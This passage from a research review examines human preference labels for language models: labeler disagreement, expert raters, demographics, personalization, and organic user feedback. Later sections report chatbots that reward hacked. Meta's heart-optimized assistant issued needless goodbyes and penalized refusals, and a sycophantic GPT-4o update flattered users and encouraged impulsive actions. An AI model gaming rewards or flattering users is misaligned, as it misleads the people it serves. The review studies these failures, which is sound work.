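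The table doesn't quite establish that labelers' differences reflect beliefs and tastes. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and never asked the labelers. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. They also report no comparison with pairs on which labelers agreed. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so length might look like a likely cause of disagreement in many of those pairs too. A labeler who picks the longer answer to save effort also produces the same entry in the table as one who picks it because they enjoy detail.

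The categories also describe pairs of responses, not the individual preferences that personalization depends on. A labeler who prefers brevity should take the same side whenever labelers disagree about length. MultiPref's 189 labelers each judged about 225 pairs, enough to check this, but the study doesn't track individual labelers across pairs.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the disagreement isn't pure chance. The researchers tested whether reward models could be used to tell a strongly disputed pair of responses from another pair. With ordinary reward models, choosing the pair with the smaller gap in scores was right less than half the time. If people disagreed only when two responses were about equally good, the disputed pair should usually have had the smaller gap. This result may be partly due to pairs that everybody called a tie, which also have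 small gaps. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. These models identified the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time, so something in the text itself makes people disagree.

Some disagreement may come from people who would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose the best. For each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics, three of them judged three responses. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more people. The researchers take this to mean that several cultural viewpoints are valid at once. For example, an acceptable answer could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories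 to form Malaysia.

However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts, almost the same as the observed 79%. The participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of distinct viewpoints. The 79% figure does show how often a forced choice would have made people reject a response they found acceptable.

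In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) suggest interpreting labelers' disagreement according to the type of task. If labelers count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is an error. If they judge whether a text is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and researchers should keep the disagreement. As a warning against forcing agreement, Kraus and Kroll cite a study of television violence whose detailed rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Comparing chat responses involves both types of task, since one response may contain a false date and the other a tone that some people dislike. Kraus and Kroll also stress that even subjective tasks contain noise, so researchers can't tell from the type of task alone what a particular disagreement means.

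### Three psychiatrists

If disagreement came mainly from carelessness or lack of skill, trained professionals should agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. Three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion of their differences, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed written descriptions of each score.

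The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 9% for how well a response explained the limits of AI to 30% for active listening. By a common standard, anything below 40% is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might encourage suicide than about those that might shame someone with ADHD.

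The disagreement was smaller in points than these figures suggest. For most types of risk, a typical rating was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. If the chatbots' answers were all of similar quality, even modest disagreement would produce a low correlation, because there would be little real variation to detect.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Expert C emphasized that users' cultures and circumstances differ in ways a chatbot cannot know.

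These views help explain the largest gap in the ratings. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for explaining the limits of AI, while Expert A's average was 3.8. Expert C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few responses included one. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Without Expert C's explanation, such uniform scores would normally suggest satisficing. The ratings are public, so anyone could check whether the 28 responses that Expert C scored differently are the ones with such a reminder.

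Lack of training probably doesn't explain this gap, and neither does carelessness, since Expert C could state the rule behind the scores. It is less certain that beliefs or tastes explain the differences on the other qualities. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 ratings but rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same score again. They also described their approaches after finishing the ratings, when people can find reasons for choices they made on other grounds.

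The paper's broader account of Expert C also depends on what a high harm score means, which the paper describes inconsistently. It first describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, averaging over 4.7. If high scores mean more harm, Expert C considered the responses both dangerous and inadequate, as Jafari and colleagues argue. If 5 is the best score, Expert C considered them almost harmless and objected mainly to the missing disclaimers.

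Averaging the ratings would hide a real professional dispute about what a chatbot should say to a person in distress. But Experts A and C also read the same written criterion differently, much as Ruth and Omar did with "helpful", and in this case their readings seem to come from sincere convictions about patient care. Those convictions don't show what Expert C would want from a chatbot as a user in distress.

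### Why groups are a poor guide to individuals

If beliefs matter, developers might hope to predict people's preferences from their age, gender or race instead of collecting labels from every user. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 judgments from 5,002 labelers of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each labeler. They added components shared by everyone in a demographic group, then repeated the experiment with people assigned to groups at random.

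Models with real groups predicted no better than models with random ones. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the basic model scored 62.2 for women, the model with real gender groups 62.3, and the model with random groups 62.4. The differences between the models were not significant for any group the researchers tested, including groups based on age, education and sexual orientation.

That model already had about 22 labels from each person, so group membership may have added little information. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested people whose labels were not used in training. The study used 147,297 labels from five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings, and trained a language model on texts preceded by the labeler's demographics, worker ID, both or neither.

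For labelers in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and worker IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. Demographics were almost useless for new labelers, because most of their benefit had come from labelers whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. For these labelers, a description such as "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified one person just as an ID would. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for labelers who shared a profile with many others.

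Other researchers have found exceptions. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which labelers' demographics improved predictions and their IDs made them worse. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that labelers' attitudes toward sexism mattered more than their demographics when they labeled it. Raj's demographic test on PRISM participants gave a similar result.

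This is consistent with the finding that beliefs predict labels. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member, known as the ecological fallacy, can lead to large errors. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white participants did, by 0.3 standard deviations on average. At that size, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen white one only about 58% of the time. Race accounts for about 1% of the variation in those ratings, and racist beliefs for about 26%. A model given only people's race would miss nearly all of the differences in belief, because most of them lie within each racial group.

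The failure of demographics is therefore a good reason not to guess people's preferences from their group. It doesn't cast doubt on whether individuals have values of their own, but it isn't evidence that they do either, because rating habits and interpretations of the instructions also vary within every group, and a worker ID would capture those differences too.

Another approach replaces demographics with a description of the person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values they seem to express. A second model uses that description to predict the person's other ratings. The profiles contained more information about people's ratings than demographics did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the original examples. People can also read their profiles and object if they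 are wrong. But the first model infers values from the same kind of ratings that the second predicts, so someone who misunderstood the scale and rated everything as harmful could get a profile that describes them as cautious.

### The argument for learning personal preferences

Many researchers see labelers' disagreements as a reason to stop training one model for everyone. Gârbacea (2026) sets out this position in full in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of labelers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer carefully qualified ones, she argues, a model trained on the combined labels will be direct with everyone. A person in the minority on several such questions will be badly served on all of them. Personalized models could serve that person better without making anyone else worse off.

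Gârbacea would limit what a model can adapt. She considers tone, length, format and technical level suitable for personalization. She would require safeguards for sensitive and value-laden topics, and would keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for all users. This is her answer to the objection that personal models would leave society without shared standards. She also addresses the objection that current models already satisfy most people. She argues that satisfied users have nothing better to compare these models with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a minority whom the models serve badly.

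The studies of offensiveness and harm are good evidence that people differ in values that affect how they judge a text. The argument also depends on the claim that disagreement among labelers mostly reflects such differences, which is less certain. Personal models would help little if the 40% in Gârbacea's example came from everyone choosing inconsistently rather than from a fixed group of people.

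She considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn. She replies that some preferences, such as those about communication style, are relatively stable, while others properly depend on the situation, so developers need more sophisticated models. Her reply works for someone who wants detail when studying and brevity when in a hurry, but not for someone who has no preference to model.

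Gârbacea's argument also depends on having a way to learn what each user wants. Most of the methods she recommends would use that person's own conversations, corrections and ratings, so her conclusion could be right even if the differences between worker IDs turned out to reflect little besides labelers' habits. That would be a bigger problem for researchers who test personalization on paid labels and assume that the results apply to users.

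The evidence is also strongest on racism, offensiveness and harm, the main topics for which researchers have measured beliefs separately, but Gârbacea would restrict personalization on these topics or rule it out. For length and format, which she considers the safest things to personalize, the evidence consists mostly of researchers' guesses about why labelers disagreed. To close that gap, a study would need to ask labelers how much detail they like in answers to their own questions, then check whether their replies predict which responses they choose. PRISM could be a starting point, since its participants described what they wanted from a chatbot before they rated one.

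## Judging other people's prompts and judging one's own

PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts and TL;DR's workers judged summaries of strangers' posts, but researchers paid both groups. Payment and perspective are easy to confuse, because most paid labelers judge answers to other people's prompts. They can occur in any combination:

| | First-party: judges answers to their own prompts | Third-party: judges answers to someone else's prompts |
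|---|---|---|
| Paid | A PRISM participant rates replies to a question they typed | A TL;DR worker compares two summaries of a stranger's post |
| Unpaid | Someone planning a trip picks one of two answers in a chat product | A volunteer compares answers meant for an imaginary user |

To measure the effect of payment, a researcher should compare paid and unpaid people who are all judging for themselves or all judging on someone else's behalf. To measure the effect of judging on someone else's behalf, they should compare people who are all paid or all unpaid. TL;DR workers and ordinary chat users differ in both ways, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference.

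People who write a prompt don't necessarily want the answer. PRISM's participants wrote theirs for a study, and unpaid people can also have other reasons for writing one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors enter any prompt they like, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some visitors presumably have a real problem to solve, but others come to test the models, for example with a riddle whose answer they already know. In a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, 82% had informally tested models with their own prompts (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, *From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026).

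### What an outsider doesn't know

Search companies have long had to deal with the difference between the people who search and the outsiders who judge results for them. The companies tune their rankings with relevance labels, which record whether a page suits a query and typically come from hired raters. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) treat the searcher's own label as the standard and count any departure from it as the rater's error.

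Raters may not know the purpose of a query. Somebody who types the name of a website often just wants to go there, and a rater who doesn't realize this won't reward the search engine for finding it. The person who wrote the query "hubble telescope achievements" wanted only scientific achievements, so pages about the telescope's faults and repairs were irrelevant, but a rater who saw only those three words couldn't have known that.

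Thomas and colleagues point out that more labels from the same raters can't correct a shared misunderstanding. Suppose that of 100 people who ask a chatbot what an annuity is, 70 want a short definition and 30 are deciding whether to buy one and want the details. An outside rater who reasonably assumes the more common purpose will always pick the short answer. Ten such raters would all agree, and they would all be wrong for 30 of the 100 askers.

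When labelers judge other people's prompts, consistent differences between worker IDs may come from different assumptions about the asker's purpose rather than from different preferences. If one labeler always imagines a curious student and another a worried retiree, their records will differ as consistently as Ruth's and Omar's did, even if both labelers would want the same answer for themselves.

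Training helps raters guess better, though it can only teach them what searchers usually want. Thomas and colleagues found that lightly trained crowdworkers agreed least with real searchers and that closely monitored raters did better. A language model did best, but the researchers had chosen the model and its prompt for how well they matched searchers' own labels.

Outsiders also don't know the asker's situation. One participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had asked ChatGPT whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The participant's stored memories included a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy. One answer discussed the general case and asked what "them" was, and the other recommended one film per night. The participant slightly preferred the second answer, but an outsider without the memories could not have known whether "them" meant films.

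Finally, a rater judging someone else's prompt has no stake in the answer and can move on to the next pair. If a chatbot gets a tax deadline wrong, the person who asked may have to pay a fine, so they have more reason than the rater to check the date or to prefer an answer marked as uncertain.

### When askers and outsiders judge the same answers

The most direct comparison comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write prompts and vote on pairs of answers. Chiang and colleagues had outside experts judge some of the same pairs. The experts agreed with the visitors 72.8% to 83.1% of the time and with each other 79.4% to 89.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the visitors' votes are of good quality, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models.

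Askers and experts agreed somewhat less often than experts agreed with each other. This would be expected if askers know something that outsiders don't, but it could also happen if everyone had the same preferences and askers were less careful. The midpoints of the two ranges are about 78% for askers with experts and 85% for experts with each other. Both rates would result if each expert picked the commonly preferred answer 92% of the time and each asker did so 84% of the time, with independent errors.

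Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some outsiders a note from the asker explaining why they asked. If the note raised agreement with the asker, the outsiders had been missing information. The askers would also have to judge some pairs twice, as a few participants did in the three-day retest, because no outsider can reliably match choices that the askers wouldn't repeat.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested how well people can predict a stranger's opinions from a profile. Crowdworkers read profiles of American opinion survey respondents, with details such as education and religion, and guessed which of two answers each respondent had given. Across 300 cases, the majority guess of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time with the same profiles. Two workers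 agreed with each other on only about 60% of cases.

Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on preferences between chatbot answers, which differ from survey opinions. They gave it the profiles of PRISM participants and asked it to predict which response each had preferred. It was right 72.7% of the time, both with the full profile and with only the person's religion. The researchers suggest that one response was often so much better that anybody would have chosen it. If so, the result shows that GPT-4 can recognize a good response, but not that it can judge from a particular person's point of view. Askers and experts on Chatbot Arena may agree for a similar reason, since both groups will usually reject a plainly bad answer.

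### Personal memories and people's own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* examined whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot knows about them. Participants, paid $14 an hour, ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent questions. They also described events from the past month. For each question, the researchers' system retrieved nine of these memories, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with them and one without. The researchers didn't tell participants which was which, and asked them to choose the answer they would prefer to receive as a user.

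The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories:

| When the model should use memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

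With the ordinary instruction (middle row), participants were almost evenly divided between answers with and without memories, but their preferences differed by model. They preferred the answer with memories more often when GPT-5.2 or Claude had written the pair, while they chose Gemini's answer without memories about twice as often as its answer with them. Instructing the model to personalize more made its answers less popular.

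Automatic judges chose the answer with memories much more often than participants did. Participants chose it in 45.0% of the 291 pairs for which they had a strong preference. GPT-5.2, which was given the memories, chose it in 67.2%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model, in 81.1%. Neither predicted the participants' choices well. GPT-5.2 matched them 58.1% of the time and Skywork 52.9%, while always choosing the answer without memories would have matched 55.0%.

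When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, the share of pairs in which it chose the answer with memories fell to 19.6%. It had apparently been scoring answers higher for matching the personal details it was given, whether or not the person wanted those details in the answer.

The participants judged answers to their own questions, but they were still prone to the habits of paid labelers. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or abnormal behavior. Their best model gave the most weight to headings and length, which have nothing to do with memory. Participants tended to choose the answer with more headings and the longer one. They may like thorough, well-organized answers, or they may have used length and layout as shortcuts, as a tired paid labeler might.

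That model was also pooled, with no vector for any individual. The researchers tested it only on people whose judgments it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy therefore came from what participants had in common, including a dislike of unjustified assumptions about themselves.

The study can't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers selected the 15 pairs per person in which memories changed the answer most. The questions also came from old conversations, so participants had presumably already received an answer and had less at stake than when they first asked. No human outsiders judged the pairs, so the results show only that two automatic judges were poor substitutes for the person concerned. A stranger who read the same memories might have done better.

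### Strangers who judge for a real user

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used paid workers to judge answers personalized for other people. The researchers took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and used a language model to list attributes of each user, such as being a Java developer. They then paired 47 of these users with prompts from another dataset, which the users had never written. Three Prolific workers, paid about $18 an hour, decided which attributes mattered for each prompt and compared a personalized answer with a generic one.

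The workers rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. Five language models doing the same task gave average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02. The models also labeled 40% to 60% of the attributes as relevant to a prompt, while each worker labeled only about 20%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that personalization doesn't consistently improve answers for users. Their workers' judgments can't establish this, because no WildChat user saw an answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. The memory study reached a similar result with users themselves as the judges, which makes the conclusion more plausible, but the two studies used different questions and kinds of personal information.

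Outsiders were better suited to an earlier stage of the study, checking the lists of attributes against the conversations. One attribute was that a user was learning French, based on a single translation request. An outsider can see that this evidence is weak, though only the user knows whether the attribute is true.

### Strangers who judge for a written persona

In other studies, raters judge for a persona, a short written description of a person. Itzhak and colleagues wrote four personas of programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models choose the better of two coding answers from each persona's point of view. To check these choices, six unpaid graduate students judged 32 comparisons for two of the personas. On ordinary coding prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language models 89% of the time. The researchers had selected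 comparisons that were easier to judge, and they call the results on the few personalized prompts inconclusive.

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, based their profiles on real people's posts on the social network Bluesky. Nine graduate students, rather than the people who had written the posts, made 419 comparisons, choosing the response that was more personalized and useful for the person in the profile. A language model agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time.

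Agreement is much lower when one of the judges is the person concerned:

| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Students with one another, for a written persona | 94% |
| Language model with students, for a profile based on posts | 90% |
| Language models with students, for a written persona | 89% |
| Outside experts with Chatbot Arena askers | 73–83% |
| GPT-4 with PRISM participants | 73% |
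| Crowdworkers with the people whose opinions they guessed | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 with participants in the memory study | 58% |

Part of this difference must come from the tasks, since guessing a political opinion is harder than spotting which code explanation suits a beginner. There is also reason to expect outsiders to agree with one another more than with the person. They all read the same description, so if it mentions a wish for simple explanations, they can all check the answers for simplicity. The real person also has purposes and tastes that the description leaves out.

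Persona-based judging can therefore validate a language model as a substitute for human readers of a profile. It can also show whether an answer follows stated wishes. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges notice mistakes in the use of personal information, two human annotators each caught 94.4% of the answers that were personalized too little, while the best language model caught 63.9%. Persona-based judging can't show whether the person would like the answer. The memory study's participants often didn't want the more personalized answer, even though the memories were their own.

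Li and colleagues tested their profiles against real people's choices. Training on these profiles improved predictions of users' reactions to books and films, compared with training on invented profiles, but made no meaningful difference on PRISM. The researchers attribute the PRISM result to reducing their detailed profiles to the dataset's fixed categories, such as age and gender. They may be right, but the profiles have not yet been shown to help predict preferences between chatbot answers.

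Judgments made on users' behalf can differ widely from users' own. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that reads a scientist's papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In tests with simulated users, a language model chose the tailored suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early study, five real users accepted roughly 60% of each kind, although all five preferred the finished personalized report to a generic one.

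In a larger study, 21 researchers used the system for their own questions and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. They also identified nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that exaggerated their expertise. When Balepur and colleagues asked language models to predict the researchers' satisfaction, the models never did better than always guessing the most common rating. The team also reviewed 31 papers on personalization from a leading language-processing conference in 2025 and found that only two included a study with real end users.

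## Feedback from ordinary users compared with paid labels

Chat products collect judgments from end users through thumbs up and down, emoji reactions and choices between two answers. Researchers call these signals organic feedback. The people who give it usually wrote the prompt and aren't working through a queue for pay, so it avoids two problems with typical paid labels. Developers could check labelers' judgments against organic feedback if it reliably showed what users want, but users choose whether, when and why to react, and the data also reflects those choices.

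### Users' thumbs and crowdworkers' verdicts

An early comparison comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had three crowdworkers judge samples of the replies and took the majority's verdict:

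| User's reaction | Number of replies | Share of sample that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers approved of replies with a thumbs up only 7 percentage points more often than replies with no reaction, since they approved of most replies anyway. A thumbs down was more informative, but crowdworkers still called about half of the disliked replies good. Users and crowdworkers agreed on about 70% of the replies that got a thumbs up or thumbs down, when each row is weighted by its number of replies. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 49%.

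When users and crowdworkers disagreed, both could have had good reasons. A user who calls a reply nonsensical knows what the question meant, while a crowdworker has to guess. But an annoyed user may dismiss a sensible reply, and some users were trying to provoke the bot. In about a quarter of conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers called 80.9% of the replies that users liked in those conversations good, compared with 91.7% in the others.

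Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested how well they could tell good messages from bad ones:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs, without the noisiest users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

Crowdworkers' labels determined the correct answer in every row, and the test included only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed. The figures therefore measure how well each model predicts crowdworkers' judgments, not users'. The model trained on thumbs may also have been at a disadvantage because users could react only to the bot's messages, while crowdworkers had judged both the bot's messages and the users' own.

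The gain from filtering has the same problem. Xu and colleagues dropped users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too often contradicted a model's predictions, in order to remove people who were careless or trying to mislead the bot. That rule would also drop a sincere user with unusual tastes, much as InstructGPT's screening did with labelers. A test based on crowdworkers' verdicts can't detect that loss, and might even show it as an improvement.

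### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta later tried organic feedback on a much larger product, its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. They chose it partly because users who gave it more often were more likely to keep using the assistant. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that the user gave a heart. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that better replies made people stay.

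About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that readers liked but didn't heart.

The model was good at forecasting hearts. Han and colleagues compared its average score for ten versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts when real users tried each version, and found a correlation of 0.95. They then used it as a third reward beside two that relied on labelers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot that gave hearts different weights:

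| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 and 1,280. The p-value of 0.034 makes the smaller gain look more certain than it is, because the calculation treats a million prompts as independent. Han and colleagues randomized users, and a few enthusiastic users can leave many hearts. The larger gain is too big for this to matter much.

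The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the chatbot raised its score by using a feature that often accompanies good replies but doesn't improve them.

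The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The helpfulness score came from labelers' judgments, so optimizing the chatbot for users' hearts moved it away from what labelers preferred. Labelers may undervalue warmth that users enjoy, but the needless goodbyes suggest that at least part of the extra affection had little to do with what users wanted. Han and colleagues also found that their heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It tended to penalize proper refusals too, because they rarely earn a heart.

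### Why Meta kept labelers' preferences at the center

Another Meta team gave organic feedback a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model based on those choices provided the main reward. Other models predicted user behavior, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

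In a small study, the models for thumbs up and for continuing correlated highly with the annotator-based model. They preferred one version of the chatbot over another about as often, and their scores mostly rose from version 7 to version 12. So annotators and users seemed to agree on which versions were better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models of user behavior were unsuitable for direct optimization, because they had four biases:

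| Bias | What happens in users' feedback | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | Prefer a long answer to a useful question |
| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs up when they leave, as the chatbot thanks them or wishes them good night | Prefer flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of thumbs up and down from others, such as making images | Recognize the activity instead of judging the reply |
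| Earlier context | Users' reactions partly reflect their mood from previous turns | Reward the mood of the conversation instead of the latest reply |

The least obvious problem is that the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varies by activity. Suppose 90% of the thumbs in romantic role-play are up, but only 60% in conversations about images. A model can then predict users' reactions fairly well from the activity alone, even if it can't identify the better of two replies to the same message. Reinforcement learning depends on that comparison. A high correlation across versions of a chatbot can hide this weakness, because the averages don't show how the model ranks replies within a conversation.

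Nie and colleagues therefore used the predicted thumbs ratings and continuations only as extra scores when selecting good replies for the training set. They kept the annotator-based model as the main reward because they could control the quality and mix of its training data.

A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model whether labelers or users supplied the judgments. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When real users tried it, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

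Agreement between the annotators was also limited. When three of them judged the same pairs from user traffic, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted a single annotator's choice 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for an untrained model. On pairs where all three agreed, the trained model was right 71.0% of the time, about 4 points better than the untrained one. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are useful for training but too noisy for evaluation. User feedback has the same limitation, since nearly every reply has only one user who could react to it.

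### Thumbs and flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

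The thumbs ratings were only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, though it presented its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't say who or what supplied the main reward, so the episode is not a clean comparison between users and paid labelers.

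Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

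A user may sincerely enjoy being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, and give the answer a thumbs up. They may regret that rating when the business fails, but it stays in the data. Choosing between two answers has the same drawback. Users know better than paid labelers what they asked for, but they still judge the advice before learning how it turns out.

### Artifacts in organic feedback

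The patterns in users' feedback resemble those in paid labels, although they have different causes:

| Source of bias | Paid labels | Organic feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | People who pass the screening and stay in the job | People who bother to react |
| Timing | Choices may change late in a shift | Reactions cluster at the end of a conversation |
| What a positive label means | The response fits the labeler's reading of the instructions | Anything from "correct" to "thanks, goodbye" |
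| Incentives | Finish quickly and avoid rejection | Little reason to be careful, and sometimes a wish to trick the bot |

Public votes add another problem, because people can vote only for what they see. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit and the question sites Zhihu and Quora. Exposure, traffic and timing affected the raw vote counts, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question. Higher-ranked answers tended to be more emotional and expressive, and slightly less explicit in their reasoning. Readers may prefer such answers, or may be more likely to vote when something moves them.

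User IDs can produce misleading results in personalization, just as worker IDs can. Suppose two people like the same answers, but one leaves a heart on every fiftieth answer they like and the other on every five-thousandth. A model that predicts hearts from user IDs would learn a hundredfold difference between them, none of it due to taste. Choices between two answers avoid this problem because both people have to pick one. But those choices would still reflect whatever position or length each person favors when not reading closely.

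Organic feedback therefore can't serve as a gold standard for judging paid labels. When the two disagree, developers have to find out why, for example by asking users what their reaction meant or checking whether the answer solved the problem. Agreement is more reassuring, but both groups might be rewarding the same superficial feature, such as length.

### Predicting individual people

So far, these comparisons have concerned users and labelers as groups. Personalization depends on whether a model can predict what a particular person will choose. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested this on visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are unpaid, and on PRISM's paid participants. They combined the two in a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench, after filtering the data in three steps:

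| Pairs that remain | Chatbot Arena pairs (people) | PRISM pairs (people) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| From people with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| On which reasonable people might differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| On which language-model judges disagreed | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

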